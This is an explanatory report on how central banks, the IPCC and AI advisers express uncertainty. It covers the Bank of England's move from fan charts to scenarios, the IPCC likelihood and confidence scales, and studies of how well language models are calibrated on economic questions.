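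In its response, the Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 recommendations and agreed that fan charts had not worked well with the public. It left open whether scenarios could replace them. More than two years later it still published fan charts but gave them a smaller role. In the July *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026), the width of the fan charts reflects forecast errors since 2004, excluding those from the pandemic, and the committee no longer uses the skew to show its view of the risks. That month the committee considered strong inflationary pressure a bigger risk than weak pressure, but the fan chart did not show this. In the invented example, removing the skew would reduce the stated chance of inflation above 4 percent from 24 to 16 percent.

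### Scenarios in the 2026 reports

The Bank introduced its new format in November 2025. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, described two main additions in *Monetary Policy Press Conference* (2025). The report now included detailed scenarios with illustrations of how Bank Rate might respond, and the minutes included a paragraph from each committee member.

In February 2026 the Bank of England still expected inflation to fall back to about 2 percent. By April the war in Iran had pushed up oil and gas prices, and the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month gave three scenarios in place of a central forecast. In Scenario A, energy prices ease as futures markets expected, and households save more. In Scenario B, energy stays expensive for longer. Inflation peaks at a little over 3.5 percent in both. In Scenario C, energy prices rise sharply and stay high, and inflation passes 6 percent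 in early 2027. Much of the difference comes from what the Bank calls second-round effects, in which workers ask for higher wages and firms raise other prices in response to the energy shock.

In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor compared the missing forecast to the announcement that London's Central line is "partially suspended". The European Central Bank had made a similar change in March. According to the blog *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, it replaced the fan charts in its staff projections with three alternative scenarios.

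A household reading the April report could not tell how likely 6 percent inflation was. In July the Bank restored the central forecast and added a milder scenario and an adverse one. All three use the same path for Bank Rate.

| | Milder | Central | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | About 3% below central | As futures markets expected | About 30% above central |
| Gas price | About 6% below central | As futures markets expected | About 60% above central |
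| Second-round effects | None | Moderate | Strong and persistent |
| Peak inflation | 3.0%, late 2026 | 3.2%, late 2026 | 4.5%, spring 2027 |
| Inflation, third quarter of 2027 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment, third quarter of 2027 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Interest rate policy under simple rules, compared with the market path | Similar for a year, then clearly lower | Similar for a year, then lower | Higher |

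Unlike separate fan charts for inflation and unemployment, scenarios can show which outcomes occur together, and here the policy depends on that combination. Unemployment reaches 5.5 percent in both the milder and the adverse scenario, but for different reasons. In the milder one, cautious households spend less, so lower interest rates would help. In the adverse one, expensive energy reduces what people can buy while wages and prices rise faster, so the rules recommend higher rates, even though these would weaken the economy further.

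The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee held Bank Rate at 3.75 percent in July, with three members voting to raise it. In November it voted 8–1 to raise the rate to 4 percent (Popowicz, 2026, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*). The Bank's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) explains the increase with two "key policy judgements". The first is that enough inflationary pressure is already on its way to justify an increase, although there is still little evidence of second-round effects. The second is that later decisions depend on how strong this pressure turns out to be, which the committee plans to assess by watching pay, pricing behaviour and slack.

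This is a good way to explain a decision. The committee announced the increase together with the best evidence against it. It also explained what had changed since July, when it had expected a weak economy to limit wage and price increases. Energy prices had risen further, and the economy had held up better than expected.

The November report also shows the limits of July's scenarios. The Bank expected inflation of around 5 percent by mid-2027, above the peak of July's adverse scenario but below that of April's Scenario C. In July it had described inflation above the adverse scenario as possible but less likely. It gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether it misjudged the risk or made a reasonable judgment and was unlucky. MNI's *BOE Needs More Varied Scenarios* reports a related complaint from Charles Bean, a former deputy governor, and the economist Michael McMahon. Bean saw no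 problem with including a recession, and McMahon thought the Bank's creaking forecasting system made it hard to produce substantially different scenarios.

### Votes, statements and interest rate paths

Published votes show disagreement within a committee, but they are easy to misread. The November vote was 8–1 because Catherine Mann preferred an increase twice as large, though all nine members wanted higher rates, according to Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026). The April vote was also 8–1, but eight members wanted to hold the rate and one wanted to raise it. An AI that reports a vote should therefore say what the minority wanted.

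In November 2025, the Bank of England began publishing individual statements in which committee members explain their votes. The committee had just voted 5–4 to hold the rate at 4 percent, with the minority preferring a cut to 3.75 percent. Governor Andrew Bailey explained that some members considered something like the high-inflation scenario more likely, while others put more weight on weak demand. New data can help settle this kind of disagreement. Members may also differ on how many jobs to risk to return inflation to 2 percent sooner, which is a value judgment.

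The balance of votes can change quickly. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) records another 5–4 vote to hold rates, with four members favouring a cut. Nine months later, every member wanted to raise rates.

The Fed shows individual views differently. In January 2012, it began publishing a chart in which each dot is the interest rate that one official considers appropriate at the end of a given year. The dots are anonymous, and readers cannot match them with the same official's inflation forecast. If one dot is at 3 percent and another at 4, the two officials may expect different inflation, or they may expect the same inflation and disagree about how much it matters.

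The spread of the dots measures only how much officials disagree. If every official chose 3.5 percent, the dots would line up, even if each official privately thought that anything from 2 to 5 percent could be right. An AI would be wrong to describe that agreement as certainty about future interest rates. In May 2025 Bernanke proposed that the Fed also publish a staff forecast with alternative scenarios, which would show more of the reasoning behind its decisions.

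Many contributors to Aikman and Barwell's collection wanted the Bank of England to publish the interest rates its members expect, and some regretted that Bernanke had not recommended it. Jagjit Chadha thought this would provide "much more clarity on the management of risks". Sweden's Riksbank began publishing a forecast of its own rate in 2007, but for several years after 2011 it kept forecasting increases while it was cutting the rate.

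Adrian Pagan warned, based on Australia's experience, that people start to treat a suggested path as "what will happen". In 2021 Philip Lowe, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, repeatedly said that the conditions for raising its interest rate were unlikely to be met before 2024. Many borrowers remembered only the date. The bank raised the rate in May 2022, and Lowe later apologised to people who had borrowed because of what he had said.

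### Adding probabilities to scenarios

*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios as "narratives without probabilities". Probability distributions, such as those behind fan charts, give probabilities but explain little about the economy. The paper's method gives each scenario a weight and uses a probability forecast as a reference for the whole set.

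A much simplified version can use the invented fan with a mean of 3.3 percent. Suppose the Bank has three scenarios in which inflation next year is 2, 3 and 5 percent. Weights of 16, 60 and 24 percent reproduce both the mean and the variance of the fan. The mean, for example, is

0.16 × 2 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.24 × 5 = 3.32

If inflation reached only 3.2 percent in the worst scenario, no set of weights could produce this mean, and the Bank would know that its scenarios were too mild as a group.

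*Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) explains how Bank staff use statistical tools to assess whether scenarios capture the main risks. The Bank partly relied on this work when it chose July's scenarios. About three months later, its inflation forecast exceeded the adverse scenario's peak. This does not prove that the tools failed, since the Bank never presented that scenario as the worst case. But any such check depends on the reference distribution. If past forecast errors are a poor guide to an energy war, weights based on them will be unreliable.

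The main weakness of fan charts is the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones, and someone has to choose which past errors count. The Bank excludes errors from the pandemic because it was exceptional. This probably makes the fan narrower, but people will most need a realistic fan in the next exceptional year.

A more immediate weakness of scenarios is that they don't by themselves show how likely each one is, and decisions usually depend on that. The Bank acknowledged in July that its illustrative interest rate paths assume policymakers know which scenario will happen, while in reality the best policy depends on how likely they think each one is.

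A rough probability may be enough, however. Suppose that raising the rate now would avoid a loss of 4 if the adverse scenario happens but cause a loss of 1 if it does not. These losses already include a value judgment about inflation and unemployment. If p is the probability of the adverse scenario, raising the rate is better when

4p > 1 − p, so p > 0.2

Two members can both vote for the increase without settling whether the chance of the adverse scenario is 30 percent or 50 percent, but a member who puts it at 10 percent should vote against the increase. In July, Bank staff similarly found that guarding against high inflation that never arrives can do less harm than guarding too little against high inflation that does arrive.

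An adviser can therefore use scenarios to explain what might happen and what to watch for, and rough probabilities to show how seriously to take each scenario. The probabilities should refer to a range of outcomes, such as inflation above 4 percent next summer, because inflation will almost never follow the exact path in a scenario. If the adviser cannot defend any probability, it can still report the break-even probability, 20 percent in this example, and ask whether the user thinks the true chance is higher.

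### What an AI adviser can borrow

An AI can use the structure of the November report almost unchanged. It can state the one or two judgments its advice depends on, give the best evidence against them, and name the data that would change the advice. If its answer has changed since July, it can explain which fact or judgment changed. It should also state what a forecast assumes. If a user asks where British inflation is heading, for example, it should mention that the Bank's central projection assumes interest rates will follow the path implied by markets.

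Some of the reasons for dropping fan charts don't apply to an AI. Bernanke was right that few people study them, and Sushil Wadhwani, a former MPC member, said that only a tiny fraction of the British population reads the Bank's publications. But an AI can give the probability without showing a chart. It can answer "How likely is it that inflation goes above 4 percent?" with "about one in four", and a user who wants the reasons can then ask for the scenario. McMahon and colleagues found that fan charts had an advantage after a large forecast error, which is a reason to give the probability even to users who asked only for a single forecast figure.

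A 2026 paper from the Central Bank of Malta uses language models to predict how people will read a central bank's statements. An AI adviser could test its own drafts in a similar way, for instance to check whether readers would mistake a scenario for a forecast. Developers would still need to test the wording on real people, because a simulated reader may miss the same problems as the language model that wrote the draft.

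The guarded tone of central banks is a worse example for AI advisers to follow. If Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, hints at higher rates, the cost of new mortgages can rise the same day, before the committee has decided anything. The Bank has good reason to write that policy is "not on a pre-set path" and to base its forecast on the interest rates that markets expect, because readers might take its own rate projections as a commitment. It also needs wording that most of the committee's nine members can accept. An AI that advises one borrower has neither problem and can say plainly what it expects.

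A central bank's forecast is also partly a promise. When the MPC writes that it will adjust Bank Rate "as necessary" to return inflation to 2 percent, it is stating a goal it has the power to pursue. An AI cannot make that promise for the Bank, and it should not treat the return to 2 percent as a fact about the economy, because getting there may require further rate increases that the user will have to pay for. Someone with a £200,000 mortgage that tracks Bank Rate pays about £500 a year more in interest because of the November increase. Another half-point rise would add £1,000 a year. The AI cannot know whether that will happen, but it can ask whether the borrower could afford it and, if not, suggest comparing the price of a fixed rate now.

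## Standard words for confidence and likelihood

A borrower who hears that another half-point rise in interest rates is "likely" may take the word to mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has made the best-known attempt to standardize such words. Hundreds of authors write its reports, and a minister reading them needs every author to mean the same thing by "likely".

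### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules. It has one scale for how well research supports a finding and another for how likely an outcome is. The likelihood scale assigns each phrase a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
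| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an author can correctly call an outcome with a 97% chance "likely", although "extremely likely" would be more precise. "About as likely as not" means the probability is near the middle of the scale, and authors must not use it to mean that they don't know.

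The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and combines ratings of the evidence and of agreement among researchers. Evidence is rated limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement is rated low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but the note gives no fixed rule for converting the two ratings into a confidence level, and it warns authors not to read confidence as a probability.

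Two forecasts can state the same likelihood but deserve different levels of confidence. For example, two forecasters might both put the chance of a recession at 30 percent, one using a method that has worked for fifty years and the other mostly guessing. The first forecast deserves more confidence, and the second forecaster will probably change the number a good deal when new data arrive.

### From evidence to a grade

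The note suggests that authors write down their own views before discussing a finding, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The team then grades the evidence and the agreement. If both are strong, it gives a confidence level or a probability. If only one is strong, it does the same where possible and otherwise reports the two grades, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports only the grades. It always writes a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter explaining how it reached its judgment.

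How much the team can report depends on what it knows. The economic examples in this table are not from the note.

| What the authors know | What they report | Economic example |
|---|---|---|
| Not even the direction of the effect | Evidence and agreement, and what the direction depends on | AI's effect on inflation over the next decade |
| The direction but not the size | Confidence, if possible | Whether a tax on sugar reduces sales |
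| The rough order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, and the main assumptions | Whether a law costs tens or hundreds of billions |
| A range | A likelihood for the range, if possible, otherwise confidence | The average fiscal multiplier |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, usually with high confidence behind it | Inflation above 4 percent next year |
| A full set of probabilities | The probabilities themselves | An inflation fan chart |

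In the first three cases, the authors should not give a likelihood. They also don't need one when the evidence is overwhelming, because they can state the finding as a fact. For example, an AI can say that a tariff is a tax without adding "very likely."

The note also recommends stating both sides of a probability, since people react worse to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving. For a training programme, this would mean reporting both that 60 percent of participants end up with jobs and that 40 percent do not.

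### Will the seventh assessment change the system?

*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, traces the scales back to the IPCC's first report, in which only the physical scientists used such language. The first common guidance came in 2000. Under a 2005 version, the IPCC's three working groups could still choose their own approach. After an outside review in 2010, the IPCC adopted the current guidance note, which it kept for its sixth assessment.

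By late 2026 there was no clear public sign that the IPCC's seventh assessment would replace the 2010 note. The IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of the physical science volume to expert review in August. In October, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when to publish the reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Outside the formal process, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, proposes an updated framework for evidence on the effects of past policies, the part of the IPCC's work closest to economics. The framework would base confidence on systematic reviews, which search for and assess all the studies on a question by stated rules. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, is a co-author.

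### How readers understand the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words as the IPCC intends. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could look up the IPCC's table at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

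Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Without numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, whereas the IPCC means 10 percent at most. The lookup table helped only a little. Printing numbers in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 percent and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17 percent.

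A larger 2014 study by Budescu and others found the same pattern among more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27 percent of people interpreted the words as the IPCC does, and 40 percent did when they also saw the numbers.

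Numbers clearly help, but most people still misread the phrases even when they can see the numbers. The IPCC's wide ranges may be part of the problem. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, and their answers fell inside the official ranges 39 percent of the time instead of 22 percent.

An AI can therefore write "likely (75 to 85 percent)" instead of "likely (66 to 100 percent)" when the evidence allows. Often it can drop the word "likely" and give only the range, as Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer when authors know enough to give a probability range. A numerical range also reduces trust in an adviser less than a vague verbal hedge does.

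### Do the experts use the scales consistently?

Experts who contribute to IPCC reports have trouble with the scales too. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts who were contributing to the sixth assessment. Half gave a probability range for "likely" with high confidence that fell within the IPCC's range. Only 18 percent did so for "likely" with medium confidence, because people moved their estimates towards 50 percent. That is a sensible reaction to weaker evidence, but it means readers can't rely on the printed range. The note calls for no confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but only 12 percent of the experts declined to give one in that case.

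Among physical scientists, 81 percent said they followed the note always or very frequently, compared with 53 percent of social scientists. There were only 16 physical scientists, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Kause and colleagues also describe earlier interviews with 14 people who had worked on two special reports published in 2019. These authors disagreed about how the scales relate, which explains much of the confusion. One considered "very confident" and "very likely" practically equivalent. Most of the others took a likelihood to be the result of a particular climate model or statistical analysis, and confidence to be a judgment of whether to believe that result. On the first reading, "very likely" already includes any doubts about the climate model, while on the second a reader still has to ask about them.

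Philosophers have found the same ambiguity in the published reports. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) argues that not all of the likelihoods are frequencies, such as the share of results in which something happens, and not all are degrees of belief.

One proposed remedy would replace the confidence scale with a five-step scale of scientific understanding. Another would tie confidence to the width of the range. An economist could then have medium confidence that the fiscal multiplier is between 0.6 and 1 and high confidence that it is between 0.3 and 1.5. A cautious minister could plan with the wide range, while a minister with many small programmes could use the narrow one. Critics doubt that the IPCC could apply this second remedy coherently, but an AI could at least report two ranges for one estimate.

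Another objection is that the scales lead authors to leave out whatever is hard to grade. The 2007 report did not assess how rapid ice flow from the polar ice sheets could add to sea levels, though it noted the omission. The 2010 note then encouraged authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe effects. But in the special reports that the interviews covered, low-confidence statements were fairly common in the chapters and almost absent from the summaries. One author explained that governments would ask why they were being given low-confidence findings. An AI that shortens a long analysis can easily make the same cut, leaving the user with only the well-understood risks.

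Governments can also use the scales to fight over a report's wording. When they approved a summary line by line in 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "dominant" because it was not part of the official vocabulary. *Uncertainty* describes such interventions as a way to slow the meeting down and raise doubts. Germany wanted stronger wording and asked why the summary called one finding "virtually certain" instead of stating it as a fact.

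### Hedging by language models

A language model's tone may not match its accuracy, and readers may misjudge both. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

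The researchers then changed the wording to match the language model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to an answer. Readers made more accurate estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study's language models are now several generations old, but its finding about length concerns readers, and there is little reason to think readers have changed.

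Training may be one cause of the confident tone. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that people who rate answers for training tend to mark down those that express uncertainty. They also found that when they asked language models to express their confidence, on average 47 percent of the confidently worded answers were wrong.

Wording can partly correct over-trust. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, for impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but", which are common in economic reports.

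Standard phrases help only if an AI uses each one at the right level of confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that language models generally did poorly at matching their hedges to their internal confidence, and that better instructions helped. One of its prompts lists phrases with probabilities, including 0.7091 for "likely" and 0.9204 for "almost certain". Readers can't infer such precise probabilities from words, and the IPCC would call a 92 percent chance only "very likely". A user who knows the IPCC's vocabulary would misread an AI that follows this list, unless the AI also gives the number.

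Two papers from 2026 start from how people interpret words like "likely". One, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compares language models with a benchmark drawn from decades of research on human readers and reports that the two differ. One of the studies behind the benchmark, from 1967, found that readers took "likely" to mean 72 percent on average. In another, from 1982, the middle half of readings ranged from 55 to 85 percent. An average is a reasonable target for an AI, but it won't prevent misunderstandings when readers differ this much.

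*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accounts for that variation by treating the confidence of a sentence as a spread of readings. It adjusts the average reading to match how often such answers are correct. A language model then rewrites the answer to convey the adjusted confidence, using retrieved examples of wording. This could correct a habit of sounding too sure, as long as someone knows which past answers were correct.

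An AI can be almost certain what the Congressional Budget Office estimated for a law and still have good reason to doubt the estimate. A minister needs to hear, in separate sentences, how confident the AI is that it has reported the estimate correctly and how confident it is that the estimate is accurate. Tests with answer keys mostly measure the first kind of confidence.

IPCC reports partly solve the problem of the missing answer key, because experts have already rated their confidence in thousands of the reports' statements. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested whether language models could identify those ratings. The models were right about half the time, and longer reasoning made them more overconfident. With a search tool, they were right almost 90 percent of the time. But they may have found the ratings in the reports, so this is weak evidence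 that an AI could rate a new economic claim. The result suggests that an AI should look for an existing expert assessment before making its own.

### Three economic claims with grades

The grades below are judgments made for this example, not the findings of an official panel.

| Policy | Ordinary claim | Graded claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary | "The rate rise will bring inflation back down." | Higher interest rates lower inflation compared with what it would otherwise have been (high confidence). The Bank of England's November 2026 increase is very likely (at least 90%) to lower it by less than half a percentage point. |
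| Fiscal | "Government spending boosts the economy." | Extra government purchases raise American output over the next two years (high confidence). With interest rates well above zero, they are likely (70–85%) to raise it by less than the amount spent (medium confidence). |
| Trade | "Tariffs make things more expensive." | A broad American tariff raises what importers pay, including the tax (high confidence). At least half of the tariff is very likely (at least 90%) to reach them. How much reaches shoppers within a year varies by product (medium evidence, medium agreement). |

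The monetary claim gets high confidence because studies using different methods in many countries mostly find that higher rates reduce inflation, and most economic models agree. It doesn't get very high confidence because the effect is hard to isolate. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so in simple comparisons higher rates can seem to cause it. To avoid this problem, James Cloyne and Patrick Hürtgen (2016) studied British rate changes that the Bank's forecasts did not explain. They estimated that a one-point increase lowers inflation by up to one point after two to three years. A quarter-point increase would then lower it by up to about 0.25 points. The true effect would have to be twice that to reach half a point, which is why "very likely" is the right term for the claim that it will be smaller. A borrower can conclude that this one increase won't bring inflation from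 5 percent back to 2, and that energy prices will have to fall or more increases may follow.

Keynesian and real-business-cycle models disagree about much else, but both predict that government purchases raise output, and most estimates agree. Confidence in this should be high rather than very high, because a few estimates for economic booms are negative. The claim that output rises by less than the amount spent rests on the many multiplier estimates between 0.6 and 1. Its likelihood of 70 to 85 percent is a judgment rather than the share of estimates below 1, because many of the studies use the same data and could share the same errors. The range also leaves room for Ramey's earlier finding that the data were compatible with multipliers of up to 2. Although the evidence is robust, confidence is medium because economists still disagree about recessions. The IPCC normally calls for high confidence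 when a likelihood is given, so the sentence that gives this likelihood must also state the medium confidence. If the Federal Reserve cut its rate to near zero, the AI should withdraw the claim that output rises by less than the amount spent.

For tariffs, the best evidence comes from the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Several teams used customs data and found that importers paid nearly all of the tax. Steel was an exception, as foreign producers eventually cut their prices and bore roughly half of it. Even if many other exporters did the same, importers would still pay about half of the tariff, which supports "very likely". Confidence is high rather than very high because a much broader tariff could also strengthen the dollar, and the earlier tariffs provide little evidence about that. No likelihood is given for shoppers' prices because one probability for all goods would be misleading.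 Many retailers raised their prices by much less than the tariff, but washing machine prices rose by at least the full amount.

### Where economics fits badly

One of the experts in Kause and colleagues' survey asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" The question shows that the scales are awkward to use when researchers disagree about the economic model. Given the conflicting estimates for tax cuts, an author team could report "medium confidence" in a figure halfway between them, even though neither the historical studies nor the New Keynesian models support that figure.

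The note offers a better way to handle this, which is to grade a cause and its effect separately. An AI could write that if households spend most of a tax cut, output will rise strongly in the short run (high confidence), and that economists disagree about whether households will spend that much (medium evidence, low agreement). The reader then knows to ask how much of the tax cut households are likely to spend. These grades are also hypothetical, and the AI would have to justify them for the particular tax cut.

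Policymakers also react to economic forecasts. Suppose an AI forecasts an 80 percent chance that inflation will exceed 4 percent next year. The central bank agrees and raises its rate, and inflation reaches only 3.5 percent. The forecast may still have been good, because the rate increase may have lowered inflation. Climate scientists handle a similar problem by stating the emissions path each projection assumes, and an economic forecast can likewise state the interest rates it assumes. But then anyone checking the AI's calibration can use only the years in which rates stayed close to those assumed, and there may be very few.

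An AI should grade the evidence for the specific policy the user is considering, because stating the assumed policy is not always enough. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data can break down when policy changes, because people change their plans once they expect the new policy. Climate scientists don't have this problem when they model the atmosphere, which doesn't respond to expectations. Thirty years of consistent studies may be robust evidence about a small change in tariffs but only limited evidence about a tariff on all imports.

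An IPCC grade also carries authority because a team of experts has debated it and outsiders have reviewed it. A language model can write "high confidence" without either step. It can earn some of the same trust by supplying the traceable account, with the main studies, the best evidence against the claim and the reason the grade is not one step higher. If it cannot supply that account, it should leave the grade out.

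## How language models perform when tested on economic questions

Economics has few sets of questions with known answers that can be used to check how often a language model's confidence is justified. Researchers have instead compared models' answers with the views of panels of economists, published findings and official statistics. These comparisons measure different things.

### Agreement with the expert panel

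Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on 885 statements that the Clark Center had put to its expert panels between November 2011 and January 2026. They compared the models' answers with 45,983 responses from 179 economists.

The prompt began "You are an expert academic economist" and asked for one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", along with one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The researchers left extended reasoning off, so the results may not apply to assistants that work through a problem before answering.

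The main measure is how often a language model chose exactly the same answer as the largest group of panellists. Gemini 3.0 Flash did so on 64.6 percent of the statements and Grok 4.1 on 45.2 percent, with the other models in between. If neighbouring answers also count as matches, such as "agree" for "strongly agree", the range is 78 to 97 percent.

Gürdal and Torul define "accuracy" as exactly matching the panel's most common vote, though they acknowledge that this vote can be wrong. Individual panellists matched it only 52.4 percent of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 language models. This doesn't make those 13 models better economists, because a model that always gave the most common vote would score 100 percent, even on questions where that vote was wrong.

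Every language model matched the panel less often on the 134 statements about what someone "should" do, by between 2.7 and 15.6 percentage points. It is unclear whether this is a fault, because professors' votes on what a government should do include value judgments, and a value judgment is not correct just because it is the most common one among professors.

The language models' answers were also further from the most common vote when the economists disagreed or many of them were uncertain. Match rates fell after 2019, but accounting for how divided the panel was removed about three quarters of the time trend. This pattern is partly a result of the scoring method. If 40 percent of panellists agree, 35 percent are uncertain and 25 percent disagree, "uncertain" is a sensible answer but counts as an error. The best reply would describe the split, which the prompt did not allow.

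More worryingly, two language models gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for two economists. On the most contested third of the statements, the figures were 61.0 and 31.2 percent. Models from the same company agreed barely more often than models from different companies. A minister therefore learns much less when three companies' assistants give the same answer than when three economists do.

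### Mild words and high numbers

The language models chose "strongly agree" in 0.1 percent of their answers, while the economists chose it in 13.1 percent of theirs. The economists' figure includes panellists who gave no opinion. Among those who took a position or said they were uncertain, about 16 percent strongly agreed. Yet the language models reported a mean confidence of 7.47 out of 10, against 5.78 for the economists. A model's answer would therefore seem less confident to a user from its wording than from its confidence score.

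The language models also differed widely in how often they answered "uncertain". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so about a third of the time and Grok 4.1 less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the panellists.

Gürdal and Torul suspected that training had taught language models to avoid strong words, so they looked for more conviction in the models' written reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for each of the five possible answers to a statement, then measured which sample each model's reasoning most resembled. "Strongly agree" had an average weight of 22.3 percent, which they interpret as hidden conviction. But all five answers had weights between 13.9 and 24.2 percent, close to the 20 percent each would get if the method could not distinguish between them. This is weak evidence that the models were more certain than their votes suggested.

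Thirteen of the 15 language models were better calibrated overall than the economists, although 14 of the 15 were more overconfident on average. To measure calibration, the researchers treated a confidence of 7 out of 10 as a 70 percent chance of matching the most common vote. They grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that matched in each group, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 21.8 for the economists and 39.1 for Grok 4.1.

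The researchers explain the contradiction by arguing that language models do well on settled questions, which dominate the average, and badly on contested ones. The measure may also explain some of it. Suppose an economist rates her confidence as 3 out of 10 on half of her answers and 8 on the other half, and matches the majority on 50 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. Her average confidence and average match rate are both 55 percent, so she is not overconfident on average. But she is off by 20 points in each group, so her calibration error is 20. A language model that always reports 7 and matches the majority 60 percent of the time has an error of only 10, although its confidence never helps anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. The real panellists spread their ratings more widely than any of the language models, and Claude 3 Haiku gave almost all its answers one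 of two ratings.

The comparison is also unfair to the economists because they rated their confidence in their own view, not the chance that their colleagues shared it. An economist who is almost certain that the majority is wrong counts as badly calibrated under this comparison even if she is right.

Another score in the study, the Brier score, gives less credit for always stating the same probability. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a match, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Always stating 50 percent would score 0.25. Only GPT-5.2 (0.238) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.247) did better. GPT-5.2 would have scored better, about 0.231, if it had stated its overall match rate of 63.6 percent every time.

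On the most contested third of the statements, Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did match the panel more often when they reported higher confidence. A developer could use a record of how often a model matched the panel at each confidence level to adjust its ratings. Without such a record, an "8 out of 10" after an economic claim gives the user little reason to rely on the claim.

### Published findings on contested questions

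*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) takes its correct answers from published research instead of a vote. It starts from a benchmark introduced in *EconCausal* (2025), which contains 10,490 causal claims from leading economics and finance journals. Each claim has a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and the direction of the effect that the original study found. A language model is given everything except the direction and has to choose among an increase, a decrease, no significant effect and a mixed effect.

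The researchers looked for claims on which people with different political outlooks would expect different results. For example, a supporter of free markets might expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while a supporter of government intervention might not. Four language models labelled the direction each side would expect for each claim without seeing the published result, and the researchers used the majority label. The two sides' expected directions differed on 1,056 claims. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications, and one accepted 94 percent of them while the other accepted 98 percent.

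Language models did worse on these contested claims than on the rest. Commercial models were right on 60.8 percent of the contested claims and 74.5 percent of the others. To check whether the models favored one side, Lee and colleagues used the 878 contested claims where the published result matched one side's expectation. The result matched the intervention side's expectation in 507 cases and the market side's in 371.

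| Language models | Right when the intervention side was right | Right when the market side was right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 commercial | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 points |
| 7 open, which anyone can download | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 points |

Of the 20 language models, 17 did better when the intervention side was right. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did better when the market side was right, by 3.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points. The average gap was 20 points in healthcare and 15 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1 point in trade.

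The gap could arise without ideology. The percentages for commercial language models imply about 139 errors on the 507 intervention-side claims and 133 on the 371 market-side claims. The error counts are nearly equal, but the error rate is higher on the market side because it has fewer claims. Someone with no political views who knew that published results favour the intervention side a little more often would guess that side when unsure, and would produce a similar gap. The language models predicted the two directions in almost the same proportions as the published results. The commercial models' errors favoured the intervention side by only about 2 in every 100, and the open models' errors by about 7.

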